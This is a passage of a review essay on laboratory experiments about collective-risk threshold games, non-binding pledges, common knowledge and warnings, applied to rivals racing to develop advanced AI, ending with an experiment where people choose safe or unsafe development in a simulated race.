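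Milinski and Innocenti, in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, saw this when they reran the 90% game with 30 groups at the University of Nottingham. They call anyone who paid less than the fair share of £20 an "extortioner", and each group had from zero to five of them. Average payments stayed below the required pace until the eighth round. The fair players' best response was usually to make up the shortfall, and groups failed when it was too large to cover.

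Milinski and Innocenti also tested whether smaller losses along the way would make people pay. In another 30 groups, every player lost £1 each time the group was behind schedule at the end of round 2, 4, 6 or 8. In 30 more, the loss rose from £1 to £4, £8 and finally £16. Payments rose before these deadlines and dropped afterwards, and the groups reached the final target about as often as groups that faced no smaller losses. This is some evidence that a series of minor accidents will not push rivals into lasting restraint. However, all the players already knew exactly how bad the final disaster would be, so they could not learn this from the smaller losses.

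Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, blames the failures of 2008 mainly on the rule against talking. If the six players have signed a treaty to pay €20 each and one withdraws, the remaining five could pay €84 between them and leave the last €36 to the one who withdrew. That player might as well pay it, since keeping €4 for certain is worth the same as a 10% chance of keeping €40. The five would then keep €23.20 each, and the sixth would keep €4 instead of €20, so nobody gains by withdrawing. The argument assumes that the five can commit to paying €84 and no more, which players who can't talk have no way of doing.

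### A known threshold and an unknown one

Barrett's more important argument is that a known threshold, with a large enough loss behind it, leaves players only needing to coordinate. The usual models of environmental treaties are prisoner's dilemmas, because each country's effort does a little good however much the others do, but isn't worth it to that country alone. With the threshold, if everyone else contributes exactly their share, a single player who doesn't contribute causes the disaster and suffers it. In terms of the restraint condition, p₁ jumps from zero to 100%, so each player does best to contribute if the others do.

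When nobody knows where the threshold lies, one player's contribution only slightly changes the odds of avoiding the loss, and the dilemma returns. Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect in Barrett's model. Players who go by averages treat a loss of between €10 and €20 as a loss of €15, and each player's contribution can still decide whether the group avoids it.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, built a game to test this, and its numbers make the logic easy to follow. Ten players each have €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost a player €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool pays €0.05 to every player, which stands for the benefit of slowing gradual climate change. All the players lose €15 unless the pool reaches the threshold. (They also had €20 that they couldn't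 spend, so that nobody would end up out of pocket.)

Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 chips. If every player buys 15, each spends €6, gets €7.50 back from the pool and finishes with €12.50. If one player buys none while the others each buy 15, the pool reaches only 135, the disaster occurs and that player finishes with €2.75.

When the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip added within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The player who buys it gains 15 cents from the lower risk and 5 cents from the pool, but an expensive chip costs €1. The ten players together gain €2 from the same chip, so as a group they should buy all 200. But if everyone else buys 20 chips, a player who does the same finishes with €10, while one who buys only the ten cheap chips can expect €18. If all ten reason this way, the pool holds 100 chips, which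 is too few to reduce the danger. Even the cheap chips then return less than they cost, and the only equilibrium in which everyone does the same is one where nobody buys any chips.

Barrett and Dannenberg ran the experiment with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, with ten groups in each of four treatments. The loss was either €15 or random, between €10 and €20, and the threshold was either 150 or random, between 100 and 200. A computerised spinning wheel set the random values at the end, in view of all the players. Before buying any chips, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw these messages, which were free to send, and knew they were not binding. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk.

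| | Average target proposed | Total pledged | Total paid | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything known | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of loss uncertain | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold uncertain | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

The results follow Barrett's argument closely. Not knowing how bad the disaster would be did no harm. But when the threshold was uncertain, 16 of the 20 groups paid so little that disaster was certain, and the other four reduced the chance only to between 80% and 93%. The prediction that people would pay nothing was wrong, though. About a third of the players in these groups paid nothing, but slightly more bought exactly the ten cheap chips, presumably as an inexpensive way to do something for the group.

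### What players promised and what they paid

Groups with an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets and pledged more chips than the other groups, but then contributed about half of what they had pledged. Their proposals and pledges alone would have made them seem more cooperative.

When the threshold was known, 98% of players paid at least as much as they had pledged. The two groups that failed did so because one member in each paid far less than promised, so one person can make a group fail when the threshold is known. When the threshold was uncertain, between 75% and 82% of players paid less than their pledge, depending on whether the size of the loss was uncertain too.

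Barrett and Dannenberg questioned the players afterwards. When the threshold was known, players trusted each other more because they could see that the others had a strong reason to keep their word. When it was uncertain, they used their announcements to get others to contribute. Only about a third proposed 200, the best target for the group. The answers suggest that players proposed less because they thought a lower figure would sound more believable and so bring in more chips.

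Non-binding promises were reliable in one treatment and nearly worthless in the other, although the students came from the same university and followed the same procedure. The treatments differed in whether a player gained by keeping a promise when the others kept theirs. A real rival's generous pledge is therefore weak evidence that it will cooperate if it would gain by breaking the pledge. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern after the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, when countries' climate pledges fell short of the agreed goal of two degrees. The comparison is reasonable, but countries also differ in wealth, past emissions and domestic politics, and any of these could have produced the shortfall.

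### How much uncertainty cooperation can survive

A range of 100 to 200 is very wide, and science can narrow such ranges. The same arithmetic shows how far it would have to. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range W chips wide, one more chip within that range lowers a player's expected loss by €15 divided by W. An expensive chip costs €0.95 once the player has got €0.05 back from the pool. Buying it is in the player's own interest, provided that the others do their part, when

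15/W ≥ 0.95,

so the range can be at most about 15.8 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, call this the dividing line. They ran three new treatments, two of them close to the line, and compared them with the groups from 2012 that had faced a threshold of exactly 150 or a range of 100 to 200.

| Threshold | Value to the buyer of the fall in risk from one chip | Chips needed for safety | Chips paid | Players who kept their pledge |
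|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | – | 150 | 151 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 155 | 154 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 160 | 117 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 165 | 113 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 200 | 77 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, four of the ten groups made themselves completely safe, and the other six had between a 30% and an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. With a range of 140 to 160, all ten groups suffered the disaster. The most any of them bought was 139 chips, one short of the point where its chances would have begun to improve.

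Cooperation broke down where a simple formula put the dividing line, even though the students had no reason to know the formula. They also did well at 145 to 155 chips, even when ten players couldn't split the total equally. At 155, for example, some had to buy more than others without discussing who would.

The dividing line also depends on the size of the loss. With a threshold range of 100 to 200, each player would have to face a loss of €95, instead of €15, for buying expensive chips to be worthwhile. This suggests that rivals who face a very large loss could tolerate more uncertainty about the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg kept the average loss at €15 throughout, so their experiments don't test this. The calculation also relies on the range having a definite upper end, at which everyone knows they are safe. In Barrett's model, coordination normally collapses if the probability tails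 off gradually instead, whether the tail is thin or fat.

### Gradual harm and a disaster at an unknown point

An uncertain threshold might still be better than none. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), ten groups played the chip game with no threshold for disaster, only the €0.05 that each chip paid to everyone. They bought 49 chips on average, compared with 77 when the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, and 151 when it was known to be 150. In theory, selfish players should buy nothing when the threshold is absent or uncertain in this way.

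The vague threat of disaster raised payments by more than half, and a quarter of the players who faced it bought at least some of the expensive chips. But the danger started to fall only after the hundredth chip, so the extra payments did almost nothing to prevent the disaster and mainly reduced the gradual harm. Players were less likely to keep their pledges under the vague threat (18%) than when no disaster was possible (33%), because they had promised more.

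Even this limited benefit may not be dependable. Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events*, report an online experiment in which such a threat made no difference to cooperation. The game was of the same broad type, in which each contribution costs the giver and benefits the group. Together, the two results give little reason to think that telling rivals a disaster lies somewhere ahead will, by itself, do much to make them cooperate.

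### Warnings that arrive halfway

Uncertainty about a threshold can shrink when scientists detect signs that it is near, but by then people may be used to not cooperating. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether a warning can still help at that stage. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia to play a version of Milinski's game in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and paid in $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. A group that fell short was certain to lose 90% of its remaining money. Players made proposals and pledges before the first round and again before the sixth.

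Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of these less informed groups unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range, either to between $84 and $156 (the wide version) or to between $108 and $132 (the narrow version).

| | Average paid | Groups that paid at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
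|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold known | $119 | 90% | 90% |
| Uncertain throughout | $101 | 30% | 42% |
| Wide warning | $109 | 40% | 38% |
| Narrow warning | $124 | 70% | 61% |

The wide warning had almost no effect. The narrow warning raised payments in the second half of the game to slightly above those of groups that had known the threshold from the start. This increase was statistically significant, but the improvement in the chance of avoiding disaster was not. Hurlstone and colleagues say that ten groups per treatment were probably too few to detect an effect of this size.

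Even after the narrow warning, only two groups in ten paid the $132 that would have made them safe, although this would have taken only $22 from each player. Stopping short was close to what self-interested players would do. In Hurlstone and colleagues' model, a player who cares only about their own money gains nothing from paying more once the group has reached about $125, because an extra dollar then costs that player more than the fall in risk is worth. The groups stopped at $124, which left them with a 39% chance of disaster, although paying more would have been better for the group as a whole.

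Uncertainty lowered the chance of avoiding disaster less in this ten-round game than in the chip game, where everyone pays once. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that it cut the average chance from 85% to almost nothing in Barrett and Dannenberg's chip game, and from 90% to 42% in their own ten-round game. One plausible reason is that players in the ten-round game could see what others paid and respond, while players in the chip game could rely only on pledges.

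Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that, to help, a warning must narrow the uncertainty to somewhere between 30% and 10% of the threshold's value. These percentages should not be carried over to other situations. Their narrow warning, which placed the threshold within 10% either way of its expected value, helped. But in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, every group that faced a range of 135 to 165 chips failed, and that range is also 10% either way. The precision needed depends on what is at stake and what each contribution costs, as the formula for the dividing line implies.

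Those warnings left the expected threshold unchanged, but in practice a warning may reveal that the danger is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026) studied this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. They recruited 750 people online, who played in groups of five, with 40 tokens per player. There were six treatments, with 25 groups in each. In two treatments, the groups spent the first half of the game expecting a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens. They then learned that it was between 135 and 165 in one treatment, and between 145 and 155 in the other.

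Both warnings made people pay much more. After the more precise one, every group paid at least 100 tokens, the old expected threshold, compared with 80% of groups that received no warning. But only 36% reached 150, the new expected threshold. That was not significantly better than the 28% among groups that had known from the start that the threshold was between 100 and 200. After the less precise warning, 28% of groups also reached 150.

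Timing explains part of this. The warning came at halftime, and five players can contribute at most 100 tokens in the remaining five rounds. A group that had contributed 50 by then, an even pace towards the old expected threshold, could reach 150 only if every player contributed the maximum in every round that was left.

Even when groups knew the exact threshold from the beginning, the higher one was harder to reach. All groups succeeded when they had to pay 100 tokens, but only 64% did when they had to pay 150. Hurlstone and colleagues believe this is the first experimental evidence that certainty about a threshold may not be enough to prevent a disaster if preventing it is expensive.

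The payoffs show why. Each player pays 20 tokens and keeps 20 when the threshold is 100, but pays 30 and keeps 10 when it is 150. A player who pays nothing and lets the disaster happen keeps 4 in both cases. Success is therefore worth much less when the threshold is high, and a player who pays 30 tokens into a failing group ends up with one. If the players had to pay all at once, paying would be worthwhile at the high threshold only for a player who saw a more than one-third chance that the others would pay their shares, compared with one-ninth at the low threshold. The disaster takes 90% of the remaining money in both versions, but avoiding it costs more when the threshold is high.

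Players' second pledges, made after the halfway point, predicted their groups' final contributions well, except in the treatment with the most precise warning, where nearly everyone pledged similar amounts. Their first pledges were not a good predictor. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that countries renew their climate pledges whenever the science changes. They don't expect warnings to be enough, and neither do Barrett and Dannenberg, who would rather have negotiators create their own penalty, with a trigger that every country knows exactly, such as the trade restrictions in the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

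### What the laboratory leaves out

The main finding has held up well. Groups usually avoid disaster when they know the threshold, face a large loss, can communicate and have to pay only a moderate amount, but wide uncertainty about the threshold makes failure much more likely. Hurlstone and colleagues found the same in Australia with a different game from the one used in Magdeburg. Their online experiment was a partial exception, because payments were no lower with a threshold between 50 and 150 than with a threshold of exactly 100. They attribute this to their range being narrower than those in earlier ten-round games.

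Milinski and Innocenti cite well over a dozen studies that use the collective-risk game, most of which add one new feature to it. They point out that such experiments can show that a feature has an effect, but not how large that effect is compared with those of other features. Schröder, Krutaj and Gächter, in *Principles of Cooperation in Threshold Collective Action Problems*, still describe behaviour in problems of this kind as understudied.

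The disasters were also very mild. In the chip game with a known threshold, students in a group that bought nothing would have gone home with €16 each, and those in a successful group with €32.50. Nobody knows whether people facing ruin would behave the same way. They might take more care or refuse to believe in the danger. Relying on students is probably a smaller problem, since the online players, whose average age was about 40, also coordinated easily when the threshold was low and known. But all the players were individuals deciding about money they had just received. The head of a company or a government answers to other people, who may see the risk differently.

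Players in these experiments knew the range in which the threshold lay and that every value in it was equally likely. Barrett and Dannenberg even let them watch the wheel spin. Real rivals seldom know the odds so precisely. The earlier research that Hurlstone and colleagues review found that uncertainty also undermines cooperation when players don't know the odds, so the experiments may well overstate how likely real rivals are to cooperate. For advanced AI, no one can say at what level of capability developers would lose control, let alone place it within a few per cent.

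A bigger limitation is that the players weren't really rivals. They could take advantage of each other's payments, but nobody won a prize for finishing ahead, and a player who paid alone lost some money without falling under anyone's power. In the simple race model, the fear of being dominated raised the confidence each side needed, from one-third to about 85%. The experiments involved nothing like that fear, so their successes show what a shared loss can do among people who have little reason to be afraid of each other.

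The experimenters also made sure that everyone believed in the danger and knew that the others had read the same instructions. Rivals outside the laboratory can't assume that everyone believes in the danger or has been given the same information.

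## Laboratory experiments on warnings, promises and common knowledge

Much of what rivals learn about each other's view of a shared danger comes from warnings, promises and public statements. In the threshold experiments, students kept almost all their pledges when they knew where the threshold was, and broke most of them when they knew only that it lay somewhere in a wide range. Other experiments help to explain when such statements change what people do.

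### How much talking helps

Researchers have known since the late 1950s that people cooperate more when they can talk. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 measurements of the effect in social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma and similar games with more players. On average, communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average player who can talk is more cooperative than about 84% of players who can't.

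The effect on cooperation was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages, which matters for rivals who mostly communicate through letters and press releases. Talk helped more in larger groups, where cooperation is usually harder.

In theory, talk shouldn't increase cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because defection is still the better choice when nobody can enforce a promise. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, analysed 35 years of experiments on the game and found that pure self-interest usually failed to explain what people did, especially the role of language.

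Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared talk with punishment. Their players divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource, which paid each of them less as the group put more into it, much as a lake yields less per boat when too many boats fish it. Groups with 10 tokens per player earned 37% of the possible maximum when they couldn't talk, and close to 100% when they met face to face before every round. With 25 tokens, each player could do more damage and had more to gain by cheating. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, gives these results for the 25-token groups:

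| Rules | Share of the maximum earned |
|---|---|
| No talk and no fines | −3% |
| Talk before every round | 62% |
| Fines without talk | 39%, before the cost of fining |
| One discussion, then fines | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fining |
| Group agreed on its own plan and fines | 93% |
| Group could have made such an agreement but didn't | 56% |

The players who talked still chose anonymously and saw only the group's total, so they could cheat without being identified. Even so, they broke their agreements only 13% of the time. When the total was too high, they scolded the unknown culprit, and Ostrom reports that a remark about "some scumbucket" investing too much was often enough to make the person keep to the agreement again.

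When players could fine each other but not talk, the cost of fining wiped out the gain. A few players fined people they suspected of having fined them. The 93% figure comes from only four groups, which had already shown that they could agree. Two other groups had the same opportunity to agree but didn't take it, so the agreement itself may not explain the whole difference.

Later experiments also favour talk over punishment. Janssen and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, had groups of five gather tokens on a screen, where new tokens appeared only if the players left enough behind. Without talk or punishment, the groups took all the tokens about 90 seconds into a four-minute round. A text chat before each round raised earnings, and in groups that started with chat, earnings stayed high after the researchers removed it. Punishment alone lowered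 earnings. When groups started with both and then lost both, their earnings fell, apparently because using punishment had weakened their agreements.

*Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* likewise found that informal agreements worked and that punishment by other players added nothing. Fines probably work better when the people fined know which agreement they broke.

Rivals are seldom as equal as these players were. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, gave the members of each group unequal amounts of money in a collective-risk game where missing the target carried a 50% chance of losing everything that remained. Only one in ten of Milinski's groups had reached the target at that level of risk. Inequality made success less likely, but communication made it much more likely. In the groups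 that succeeded, the rich players tended to signal early that they would carry more of the burden. This suggests that the stronger rival should concede first, although the researchers didn't assign the rich players to be generous, and generous players may simply have been in more cooperative groups.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), another collective-risk experiment, found that communication helped cooperative players keep contributing after their group had fallen behind but had no effect on committed free riders.

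### When a promise carries information

Players in a stag hunt have a good reason to keep a promise to cooperate if the other player believes it. In 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that the promise may still be worthless, using a stag hunt in which a player receives the following payoffs.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 9 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 8 | 7 |

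A player who plans to hunt hare gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if the other hunts hare. That player therefore wants the other to hunt stag, and will promise to hunt stag too. A player who does plan to hunt stag will make the same promise, so the other player learns nothing from hearing it.

The objection applies to races. In the race at 30% and 35%, a side that races gets 2 if its rival holds back and −2.5 if its rival races too, so a side that has decided to race has a strong motive to promise restraint. The objection doesn't apply to Skyrms's stag hunt, because a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does and a hare hunter gains nothing by lying.

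Other economists thought that talk would work anyway, because a sender who expects the other player to believe a promise does best by keeping it. Joseph Farrell suggested that Aumann's objection is compelling if the sender has chosen a move before speaking, but less so if the sender speaks first.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both ideas with 252 people in Barcelona. In each pair, one player marked their intended move on a form, and the other read it before choosing. Players changed partners every round and never learned who their partners were. Charness used three stag hunts and, for comparison, a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunts, hunting stag was worthwhile only if a player was sufficiently sure that the other would do the same, with the required probability ranging from two-thirds to seven-eighths depending on the game.

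| | Senders who promised to cooperate | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before the sender's choice | 95% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, message after the sender's choice | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before the sender's choice | 79% | 2% |

In the stag hunt, a one-line message on a form from a stranger was enough to bring most pairs to the better outcome, even though the sender could have gained by lying. In the prisoner's dilemma, most senders still promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of them did, and the other players didn't believe the promises.

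Farrell's point about timing was also supported. When everyone knew that the sender had already chosen, promises worked much less well, and by Charness's strictest test the results were no different from those without messages. Of the six groups, two cooperated almost all the time, two hardly at all, and two never settled into either pattern. The timing result may be a reason to give less weight to a pledge of restraint from a rival that has already committed its money and staff to racing.

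Some evidence still supports Aumann's worry, however. Charness describes an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which both players sent messages. In a stag hunt like Aumann's, players hunted stag only half the time even after both had promised to. When a hare was worth the same whatever the other player did, they hunted stag 96% of the time after the same promises. Charness then ran Clark and colleagues' version of Aumann's game in Barcelona with one-way messages on paper, and 84% of pairs cooperated. It isn't clear whether the difference came from the number of messages, the use of paper or the participants.

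*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compares promises with seeing what the other player did in the previous round, using a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a game of Chicken. Promises worked better when the payoffs gave players a reason to be truthful, and observation worked better when they didn't. Rivals who would gain by breaking a promise need to see each other's conduct, while rivals in a stag hunt may be able to rely largely on promises.

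### Whether each side knows that the other knows

A promise or a warning can also fail because the sender isn't sure that it arrived. In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein used the electronic mail game to show how serious this problem can be.

Suppose that A and B normally race, but A learns of a danger that turns their race into a stag hunt. A's computer sends a warning to B's computer, which automatically sends a confirmation. A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does.

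If A receives no confirmation, either A's warning or B's reply got lost. The warning is slightly more likely to have been lost, because B could reply only if the warning arrived. If it was lost, B doesn't know about the danger and will race. So for A, the chance that B will hold back is at most just under half. If A needs more assurance than that, A races.

If B received the warning and replied but heard nothing more, B thinks it slightly more likely than not that the reply got lost, in which case A is about to race. B therefore races too. The same argument applies however many messages get through, so both sides race even though both know about the danger and know that the other knows.

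This conclusion depends on how much assurance each side needs. In the stag hunt at 30% and 35%, each side needed only a one-third chance that the other would hold back, so a chance of just under half is enough and the chain of doubt never starts. When the fear of being dominated raised the required chance to about 85%, no number of private confirmations would be enough. Frightened rivals may therefore need a public statement, while a private message could be enough for calmer ones.

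Rubinstein's work was theoretical, but later researchers have tested whether people treat common knowledge differently. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) asked people to imagine working in a market. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that depended on the butcher making hot dogs. The researchers varied how the players learned that hot dogs were profitable that day. In some cases a messenger told one player, sometimes adding information about what the other knew. In others, a loudspeaker announced the news to everyone.

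Thomas told the Harvard Gazette in *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) that about 15% of players tried to cooperate when their knowledge was private, 50% when it was shared and 85% when it was common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives similar figures of about 10%, just under half and 90%. The profits from cooperating were the same in all three conditions. The effect is unlikely to result from chance in one small sample, since the study included four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

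Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher found something similar in a game where the least effort by anyone in a group limited what everybody could earn. Players who had finished the game left advice for the next players. The advice worked best when the experimenters gave it to the whole group and also read it aloud, so nobody could wonder whether the others had paid attention.

These experiments offered people a gain. An experiment by Cachon and Camerer, which Charness also describes, comes closer to a shared loss. Each player chose a number and did best by staying close to the middle choice in their group. The group could settle on a low number or on a high one that paid everyone more. Partway through, the researchers changed the payoffs so that only groups that coordinated on a high number could avoid losing money. Groups moved towards the better outcomes when everyone knew that everyone faced this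 change, but the middle choice stayed the same when players knew about it only privately.

People can't always tell whether something is common knowledge. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) reports three experiments with 802 people, using a game in which players could share knowledge to some depth but could never have common knowledge, and had to work this out for themselves. Most behaved as if they had common knowledge even when they shared very little, and they were about as sure of their choices, despite heavy penalties for failing to coordinate.

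Thomas and colleagues told their players exactly who knew what, which may explain why those players were more careful. Bolander and colleagues' result is encouraging because real people don't get caught in Rubinstein's endless chain of doubt. But it also suggests that a few private conversations could leave two rivals convinced they have an understanding when they don't.

A public event is a better guide to common knowledge than reasoning through layers of beliefs about beliefs. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) showed people videos of incidents such as a coffee spill that two security guards witnessed, either in plain view of each other or from separate hiding places. They asked whether it made sense to attribute 18 layers of beliefs about beliefs to the guards. When the guards had watched in plain view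 of each other, 89.5% agreed, compared with 17.5% when they had watched in secret. Participants couldn't have followed 18 layers of reasoning, but they recognised that the event was public.

Common knowledge is approximate when everyone thinks a fact is very likely, thinks it very likely that everyone else thinks so too, and so on. According to formal work cited in *Beyond unison*, a 2026 paper on music-making, approximate common knowledge produces nearly the same behaviour as strict common knowledge. A joint public statement can therefore work even if there is a small chance that somebody missed it.

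### Who gives the warning

In the market experiment, participants had no reason to doubt the loudspeaker announcements. Outside the laboratory, a warning often comes from someone who would benefit if others acted on it. A company behind in a race gains if the leader slows down, so the leader may suspect that company's warnings even when they are true. Rivals have just as much reason to doubt the leader's reassurances.

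Crawford and Sobel worked out the consequences in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose a danger is equally likely to have any level from 0 to 100, and only the messenger knows the true level. The listener wants precautions that match the danger, while the messenger wants them 10 points higher. If the listener believed every figure, a messenger who saw a danger of 40 would report 50. The listener knows this, so he can't trust exact figures.

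The messenger can still say credibly whether the danger is above or below 30. The listener responds with precautions of 15 for a low danger and 65 for a high one, the middle of each range. A messenger who sees a danger of exactly 30 wants precautions of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Below 30 the messenger prefers 15, and above 30 the messenger prefers 65, so the messenger has no reason to lie in either case. The messenger cannot credibly be more precise than this. A larger difference in interests makes the "low" range smaller, and when the difference reaches 25 points, no message is informative.

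Listeners discount what an honest messenger says just as much if they can't tell that the messenger is honest. Details lose credibility first, so listeners may believe an interested party that says there is some danger but not its estimate of how much. This is a serious problem for a shared loss, because whether a rival should hold back can depend on whether the risk is 10% or 30%.

The problem is worse when the messenger is also one of the players. *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas* studies groups whose members each have some private information about how much a joint project is worth. A member always benefits from claiming that it is worth a lot, because the claim encourages others to contribute and has no downside for the speaker. In theory, then, such messages can't improve anyone's decisions. But the paper cites earlier evidence that some people dislike lying,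 so talk might help a little in practice. Cai and Wang found support for this in a 2006 experiment based on Crawford and Sobel's model. Messages became less informative as interests diverged, but senders were more truthful, and listeners more trusting, than the theory predicted.

An independent source can avoid the conflict of interest. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment in which Milinski and colleagues asked groups of six students to pay for a newspaper advertisement about protecting the climate. Half the groups first read a summary of climate research from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, and they paid more. Payments also rose substantially when players could give publicly and gain a good reputation. But the other half received no expert summary, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the institute's independence from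 the effect of the facts. A better test would give two groups the same warning, one from an independent institute and one from a competitor.

An interested party can also back its words with a costly signal, an act that wouldn't be worthwhile for someone who didn't mean them. In the race model, suppose a sceptic puts the danger at 10% and 15%, a believer puts it at 30% and 35%, and both sides will race unless the signal persuades the rival to hold back. A sceptic who sends the signal and then races alone gets 4 instead of −0.5, a gain of 4.5. A believer who sends it and then holds back gets 3 instead of −2.5, a gain of 5.5. Sending the signal would therefore have to reduce the sender's payoff by between 4.5 and 5.5 to be worthwhile for the believer but not for the sceptic.

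Such a signal would use up most of what the believer hopes to gain, so spending money is a poor way to prove good intentions in a race. It would be better to do something that is a small sacrifice for a side that intends to hold back but a large one for a side that intends to race, such as giving up equipment that is useful only for racing or letting inspectors in.

Laboratory evidence suggests that costly signals can help players coordinate. Charness describes an experiment in which Van Huyck and colleagues auctioned the right to play a game with several possible outcomes, some better for everyone than others. A player who paid a high price presumably expected the group to do well, and the others could infer this. Groups that went through the auction tended to reach the best outcome, while groups without an auction never reached it. But the auction may also have selected optimistic players,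 and rivals in a real race can't screen out pessimists this way.

### From people to firms and governments

The results about incentives are the most likely to apply to organisations. Rubinstein's argument, for example, holds for two governments as well as for two people with computers. Firms and governments may also make more reliable promises than Charness's anonymous players, because they have reputations.

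The large benefit from face-to-face talk may not carry over so well to organisations. That depends on why talk works. *I Cannot Cheat On You After We Talk* contrasts two explanations. Some psychologists believe that talking builds trust by creating empathy, while the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri emphasises social norms. Two chief executives might well come to like each other, or feel bound by their word, but their boards, investors and successors would not have been in the room. If talk instead works mainly by helping people find a plan that suits them all, organisations should benefit almost as much as individuals.

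Trust also appears to be less strongly linked to cooperation among groups than among individuals, according to a review of experiments by Balliet and Van Lange (2012).

Public commitment has a mixed record. In *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, strangers played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could make public statements beforehand. Some forms of communication didn't help, and cooperation fell when players could publicly commit themselves to a move. This is only one experiment with individuals, but it is a reason not to assume that binding public pledges will always work better than informal talk.

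None of these experiments tested how rivals respond when the size of the danger is in dispute and the warning comes from one of them.

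## Simulated AI races and shared resources, played by people and by AI agents

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added a prize for finishing first, which the threshold experiments lacked. They recruited people online, paired them up, and asked each person to run a company in a technology race.

### A race with a prize

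In each round, both players choose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moves a player's company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moves it 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earns more in each round. Two safe players earn 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If the two players choose differently, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

The race lasts at least five rounds. It has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which will be the last. The company that has gone furthest wins 100 units, or each company gets 50 if they tie.

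A setback can wipe out everything the winner earned in the race. Its probability is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum at 10%, 60% or 90%. At a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose unsafe development in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything. Only the winner or tied companies can suffer a setback.

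Two players who always choose safe can expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 units each. Two who always choose unsafe can expect 68(1 − p) each, where p is the maximum risk. The table gives a player's expected earnings if both players stick to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
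| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, the players have no dilemma, because racing is the better choice whatever the rival does and two racers earn slightly more than two safe players. Once the maximum risk passes about 13%, two safe players earn more than two racers. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs in the table form a stag hunt. At 60%, a player should choose safe only if they are at least 68% sure that the rival will too, but at 90% a 3% chance is enough.

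Real players can also mix safe and unsafe steps, which brings back the temptation to race. One unsafe step beats a rival who always chooses safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that step carries a 10% risk of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99. Restraint can therefore last only if players respond to each other's unsafe steps.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would choose unsafe less often at 90% risk than at 60%. But from the second round on, 56% of choices were unsafe at both levels, even though the extra risk cut the value of constant joint racing from 27 units to 7.

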